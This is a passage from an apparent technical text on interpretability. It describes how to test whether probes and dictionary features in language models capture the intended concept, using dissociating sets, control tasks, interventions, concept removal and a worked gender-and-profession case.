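Testing cases where the target and a proxy disagree can rule out only the proxies the researcher has listed, so the test depends on how complete that list is. Collin Burns argued in 2022 that a model would have few truth-like features, so a researcher could check them all and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing many people's beliefs would be useful for a language model. Neither side gives a count of these features.

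### When nobody can label the disagreements

When the target is truth, the most important disagreements between target and proxy are on questions that people get wrong without knowing it. Nobody can label these questions, but a researcher can simulate the situation with a weaker labeller. The researcher collects common misconceptions and finds a person who believes them or a small model that repeats them. This labeller labels the training set, which contains only other questions that it answers correctly, and the misconceptions become the test set.

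A probe that repeats its labeller's misconceptions has learned something close to the labeller's beliefs. Even if the probe avoids those errors and answers correctly, it may fail when the labellers are people and the model contains knowledge they lack. Language models are trained on human text, so they may represent what people generally believe much more prominently than the beliefs of one weak labeller.

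A researcher can also test a probe on questions whose answers will become available later, such as forecasts or calculations that a program will check. The researcher records the probe's outputs and scores them once the answers are known. For questions that no one can ever settle, the researcher has to rely on indirect evidence from the tests below.

### List the rivals and separate them

The researcher should list the rivals before looking at any results. The list should include surface properties such as length and vocabulary, the text's source and format, opinions it mentions, and the labeller's own beliefs. It should also include broader and narrower versions of the target. "Mentions of harm" was such a rival for refusal in the chat dictionaries described earlier.

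Farquhar and colleagues show how easily one can miss a rival explanation. Their prompts contained Alice's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and ended with "I think it is", followed by "positive" or "negative". The methods seemed to find Alice's opinion, but the researchers note that the methods may only have found whether the final word matched the one in Alice's opinion, which predicts the same results. One could separate these explanations by expressing her opinion without "positive" or "negative", for example as "Alice wants to watch it again". Only a feature for her opinion should still work.

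For each rival, the researcher then builds a dissociating set of test examples on which the target and the rival disagree. With two yes-or-no concepts, a full test has four groups: both present, both absent, and each present without the other. The researcher reports accuracy for each group, because the average can hide complete failure on the disagreements. If the target and the rival disagree on 5 per cent of the test texts, a classifier that follows the rival scores 95 per cent overall but zero on those texts. The previous section explains how many disagreements to collect.

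High accuracy on examples where the target and the proxy agree, with below-chance accuracy where they disagree, is the sign that the classifier has learned the proxy. Accuracy near chance where they disagree could mean that the classifier follows a mixture of the two, or that those examples are too unusual for it to classify reliably.

### Train on control labels

A powerful probe can score well by memorising its training labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on meaningless labels. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. In the control task, each distinct word received a random label that it kept everywhere. Words recur, so a probe that memorises them also does well on new sentences. The probe's selectivity is

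$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

If both accuracies are high, the real result is weak evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second, but much less selective. They also found that, on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

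Low selectivity can be misleading. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task differs from real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is the best solution to the control task but not to the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 94.3 per cent on the real labels and 74.5 per cent on the control labels. This made it the least selective of the paper's probes, but another test in the paper gave the opposite result. Using the control task assumes that only the probe can learn random labels, but activations also carry information that helps with the task, such as which word is present.

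High selectivity doesn't rule out a proxy either, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it as a sign that the activations encode the target property. In the earlier example of short true sentences and long false ones, a probe for length would score perfectly on the truth labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it had found the wrong concept.

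Researchers can rule out a proxy with a control designed for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning lets the model solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other relationship between the activations and the labels.

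For example, suppose early activations succeed 80 per cent of the time and late ones 20 per cent, with equal numbers of both. A probe that uses only position has an AUROC of 0.80 on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. In the experiment, selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 probes in the layers that the main text covers, averaging 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen-2.5-7B, so the probes use more than position.

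A researcher can test whether length is a proxy for truth by shuffling the truth labels among texts of similar length. If the probe does equally well on the shuffled labels, its accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything beyond length. When a proxy predicts the target perfectly, shuffling changes nothing, because all texts with the same value of the proxy already have the same label. The researcher then knows that the data cannot separate the proxy from the target.

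### Change the labeller and the template

A feature for the truth of a statement should classify the statement the same way however the researcher words the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, using Chinchilla-70B and three natural prompt templates. The default template was a question about whether an answer is true or false. The second began with an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The third described a "Professor Smith" who had been given the same instruction.

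Unsupervised methods did poorly with the default template. They did better with the other two, and this was especially true of principal component analysis and k-means. The differences were less systematic in other models. It isn't clear which template best reveals the knowledge stored in the model, so the most accurate one isn't necessarily the right choice.

The researcher should count how often the verdict on the same statement changes between templates, because average accuracy can hide these changes. Two templates that both give 80 per cent accuracy can produce different verdicts on up to 40 per cent of the statements.

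To check whether a probe has learned the labeller's beliefs instead of the intended concept, a researcher can have two people who tend to make different mistakes label the same texts. The researcher then trains one probe on each set of labels and compares the probes on texts where the two people disagree. If each probe matches its own labeller's labels, the probes have learned the labellers' beliefs. If both probes classify the texts the same way, they have at least not learned mistakes specific to one labeller. This test misses mistakes that both people make, so it helps to choose people with different backgrounds. If a language model wrote the training texts, the researcher should also test the probes on texts from another writer.

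### Intervene on the feature

The tests so far show what a feature predicts, but the model may not use it. To find out, the researcher should change the feature on inputs from the dissociating set and see how the output changes. Suppose they transfer the profession feature from a biography of a female professor to one of a male nurse. The model should then describe a male professor. If the pronouns change too, the feature also carries gender.

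With a dictionary, the edit should leave the reconstruction error alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend

$$h'=h+D(z'-z),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ and $z'$ are the feature strengths before and after the edit, and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. If the researcher instead replaces $h$ with the dictionary's reconstruction, the output can change even when $z'=z$. The researcher also needs a comparison with random edits of the same size, since any large change to an activation may disturb the output.

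#### A swap that works through the wrong route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a successful swap can mislead, because swapping a direction can make a model behave as if a concept had changed even when the model doesn't normally use that direction for the concept. Part of such a direction correlates with the concept but has no effect on the output. The other part can affect the output but normally stays the same, so it carries no information about the concept.

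Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which each activation has three entries. Input A has the activation $h_A=(2,0,1)$, input B has $h_B=(0,0,0)$, and the output is the sum of the second and third entries. The output is 1 for A and 0 for B, and only the third entry causes this difference. The first entry also differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but is zero for both inputs.

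Now take the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which ignores the third entry, and swap this part of A into B:

$$h_B'=h_B+v\,v^{\top}(h_A-h_B)=(1,1,0).$$

The output for B changes from 0 to 1, as it would if $v$ carried the concept. The swap takes the difference in the first entry and adds half of it to the second, where it affects the output.

Deleting $v$ from A gives the same false result. We get $(1,-1,1)$ and the output falls from 1 to 0, so $v$ also looks necessary. Copying the first and second entries separately from A to B reveals the mistake, because the output stays at 0 each time. Copying both in full gives $(2,0,0)$ and also leaves the output at 0.

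If swapping a whole component affects a model's predictions less than swapping part of it, that is therefore a warning sign. This happened in a real model on a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Swapping one direction inside a layer had a large effect on the predictions, but swapping the whole layer did not.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that such cases are illusions. The dispute matters less if the researcher only wants to steer the model, because the edit changes the output either way. It matters for monitoring because a monitor that reads $v$ in the example would report the first entry, which doesn't affect the model's output. The monitor would give the wrong answer if that entry ever stopped matching the third.

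#### When the search does the computing

Distributed alignment search, described earlier, rotates the activation before it swaps a concept and reverses the rotation afterwards. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rotation with more flexible reversible functions. It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, such functions can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it.

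The main assumption is that the activations preserve all the information in the input. If they do, a flexible enough function can compute the target concept from them and write an activation that produces the required output. A successful swap would then show that the function computes the concept, but not that the network does.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to look for one. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They tested the hypothesis that the model represents the order in which the names appear, and measured interchange accuracy on held-out examples.

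Flexible functions could match the hypothesis to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, although only the larger models had learned the task. With these functions, the models reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent when their weights were random, whereas rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model. On the equality task of Geiger and colleagues, flexible functions reached over 80 per cent in a small network with random weights. They also removed a difference between layers that rotations had shown, so the conclusion about where the network represents equality depended on the type of function.

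Flexible functions did not always succeed. When the hypothesis was that the network copies its first input, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every type of function. Sutter and colleagues think the functions were too small for this task.

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the general problem with flexible maps, but it assumes that the network represents the concept linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. A researcher can at least run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. The search fails this test if its accuracy is about as high on the random copy as on the trained network.

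### Remove the concept and look for it again

If a feature contains all of the target, removing it should leave no information about the target in the activations. To check this, the researcher has to train a new probe after the removal, because the old one relies on the direction that was removed.

Suppose the target $t$ is either 1 or −1, and the activation has the entries $x_1=t$ and $x_2=t+e$, where $e$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that uses only $x_1$ is always right. If we set $x_1$ to zero, this probe can no longer predict $t$, so the target appears to have been removed. But a new probe that uses $x_2$ is still right 97.7 per cent of the time.

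If later layers use the sum of $x_1$ and the second copy, deleting $x_1$ changes few answers even though the model was using it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs it. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about backup routes in general.

The removal of a concept has failed if a new probe can still predict it better than always guessing the most common answer. If a linear probe finds nothing, the researcher should also try a small neural network as the probe. Probes for other concepts should still work after the removal, because a large enough deletion would remove every concept.

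The researcher can also remove a suspected proxy, such as text length, instead of the target. If a truth probe trained on the original activations then stops working, it probably relied on length. This result is clearest when the length feature does not predict truth among texts of equal length.

### A worked case: gender and profession

Muhamed and colleagues used this kind of removal to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong concept. The target was whether a biography from Bias in Bios describes a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

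The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M. The researchers corrected it with SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024:

1. Find the dictionary features that contribute most to the classifier's predictions.
2. Decide which of these features are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If needed, retrain the classifier on the original training set with these features still at zero.

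Muhamed and colleagues compared general dictionaries of 32,768 features with specialised ones that they had fine-tuned on 8 million tokens, retrieved using five biographies as seeds. They also cut the general dictionaries to 4,096 features, to imitate dictionaries that lack many of the concepts in biographies, and fine-tuned the smaller versions too.

In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as "man". A classifier that ignores gender and gets every profession right would score 50 per cent. All figures are for the balanced set.

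| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Lowest profession accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| General dictionary | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Specialised dictionary | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| General dictionary, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised dictionary, retrained | 93.4% | 51.9% | 89.5% |
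| Shortened general dictionary | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Shortened dictionary, then specialised | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |
| Shortened general dictionary, retrained | 80.0% | 68.8% | 57.1% |
| Shortened dictionary, then specialised, retrained | 93.2% | 52.1% | 88.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

We can recover more detail from the first two columns. Let $a$ be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, whose gender matches the training pattern, and $b$ the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. A wrong profession in the second pair of groups counts as a right gender, so

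$$\text{profession}=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad \text{gender}=\frac{a+(1-b)}{2},\qquad b=\text{profession}-\text{gender}+\tfrac12 .$$

The uncorrected classifier was right on 99.3 per cent of biographies where gender matched the pattern ($a$) and 24.5 per cent of those where it didn't ($b$). A test set drawn from the training data would have contained only biographies that matched the pattern, so it would have shown almost no errors.

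The same calculation casts doubt on the main result for the specialised dictionary. Its $b$ is $90.2-53.4+50=86.8$ per cent. This is the average of two groups, so the lower one cannot be above 86.8 per cent, but the reported minimum is 88.5. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers measured the groups on a slightly different sample. The gain over the general dictionary before retraining may therefore be closer to 11 points than the reported 12.5. The other rows are consistent.

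Retraining reduced the difference between the full-sized dictionaries to half a percentage point, with minimum accuracies of 89.0 and 89.5 per cent. The classifier could therefore make up most of the earlier difference by adapting to the edited activations, and specialising the full dictionary brought almost no benefit after retraining. Specialising the shortened dictionary still raised the minimum accuracy after retraining from 57.1 to 88.5 per cent. Domain text therefore helped most when the dictionary lacked the features that needed to be removed.

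Retraining is also a rough test of whether gender was removed. Gender still predicted every training label, so a new classifier could have used it again. The classifier retrained with the shortened general dictionary did so, and its gender accuracy stayed at about 69 per cent. With the full dictionaries, gender accuracy fell to about 52 per cent, which suggests that gender had become hard to read from the activations. A more direct test would train a new probe for gender on the edited activations, using balanced data.

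Muhamed and colleagues chose which features to remove using balanced labels, which limits what their experiment shows, because SHIFT is meant for cases without such labels. In SHIFT, a person reads the features and decides which ones are irrelevant. They instead used the balanced set to find up to 200 features with the most influence on gender accuracy, then chose how many to remove by profession accuracy on a development set. The results show that the dictionaries contain features whose removal separates profession from gender, but not that someone without balanced labels would find them. Someone who has the labels could train on balanced data directly, which gave the best minimum, 91.9 per cent.

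### Check a named concept for other information

A coordinate can predict its concept perfectly and still carry something else. This problem, called concept leakage, is best known from concept bottleneck models, such as the bird classifiers described earlier, which choose a class using only their predictions of labelled concepts. Rocchi and colleagues write the training loss of these models as

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}} ,$$

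where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept labels.

Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, and no other concept on the list separates them. If the model predicts "black wings" with a probability of 0.99 for both, the classifier can't tell the species apart, and the class loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If the model instead predicts 0.99 for one species and 0.90 for the other, the classifier can use the difference to identify the species, which lowers the class loss to about 0.01. The concept loss rises by 0.05 on average, so training favours the unequal predictions for any $\lambda$ below about 14.

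Both probabilities still count as "yes", so the accuracy for black wings remains 100 per cent. But the explanation "the model chose this species because of its black wings" would be false. The same can happen in a dictionary whose labelled entries must also help predict an answer, as in Yang and colleagues' work.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou forced each prediction to be yes or no, which removes the difference between 0.99 and 0.90. This does not remove all leakage, because the model can also encode the class in its mistakes. With 312 concepts, one mistake lowers a bird's concept accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, and a different mistake for each species would identify every species.

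A stricter test is to train a new classifier to predict class from the concept predictions, using only examples that share the same true value for each concept. Its accuracy should be no better than chance, and anything higher indicates leakage. For a language model, a researcher could take biographies of people in the same profession and try to predict their gender from the profession feature alone.

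### Repeat the search with new seeds

The final test is to repeat the whole search with new random starts and new samples of labels or pairs. In Farquhar and colleagues' test with company texts, some runs of contrast-consistent search found the correct topic and others matched Alice's wrong answers, although only the probe's random start differed, so a single run would not have revealed the problem. The researcher should compare the runs' predictions on the dissociating set, because runs that found different concepts can have the same accuracy on ordinary examples. Even if all runs agree, the feature still has to pass the tests for rivals.

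The researcher should also repeat the search on a network with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study in which dictionaries for trained and untrained networks received similar interpretability scores in several settings. Such scores cannot show that a feature represents something the network learned.
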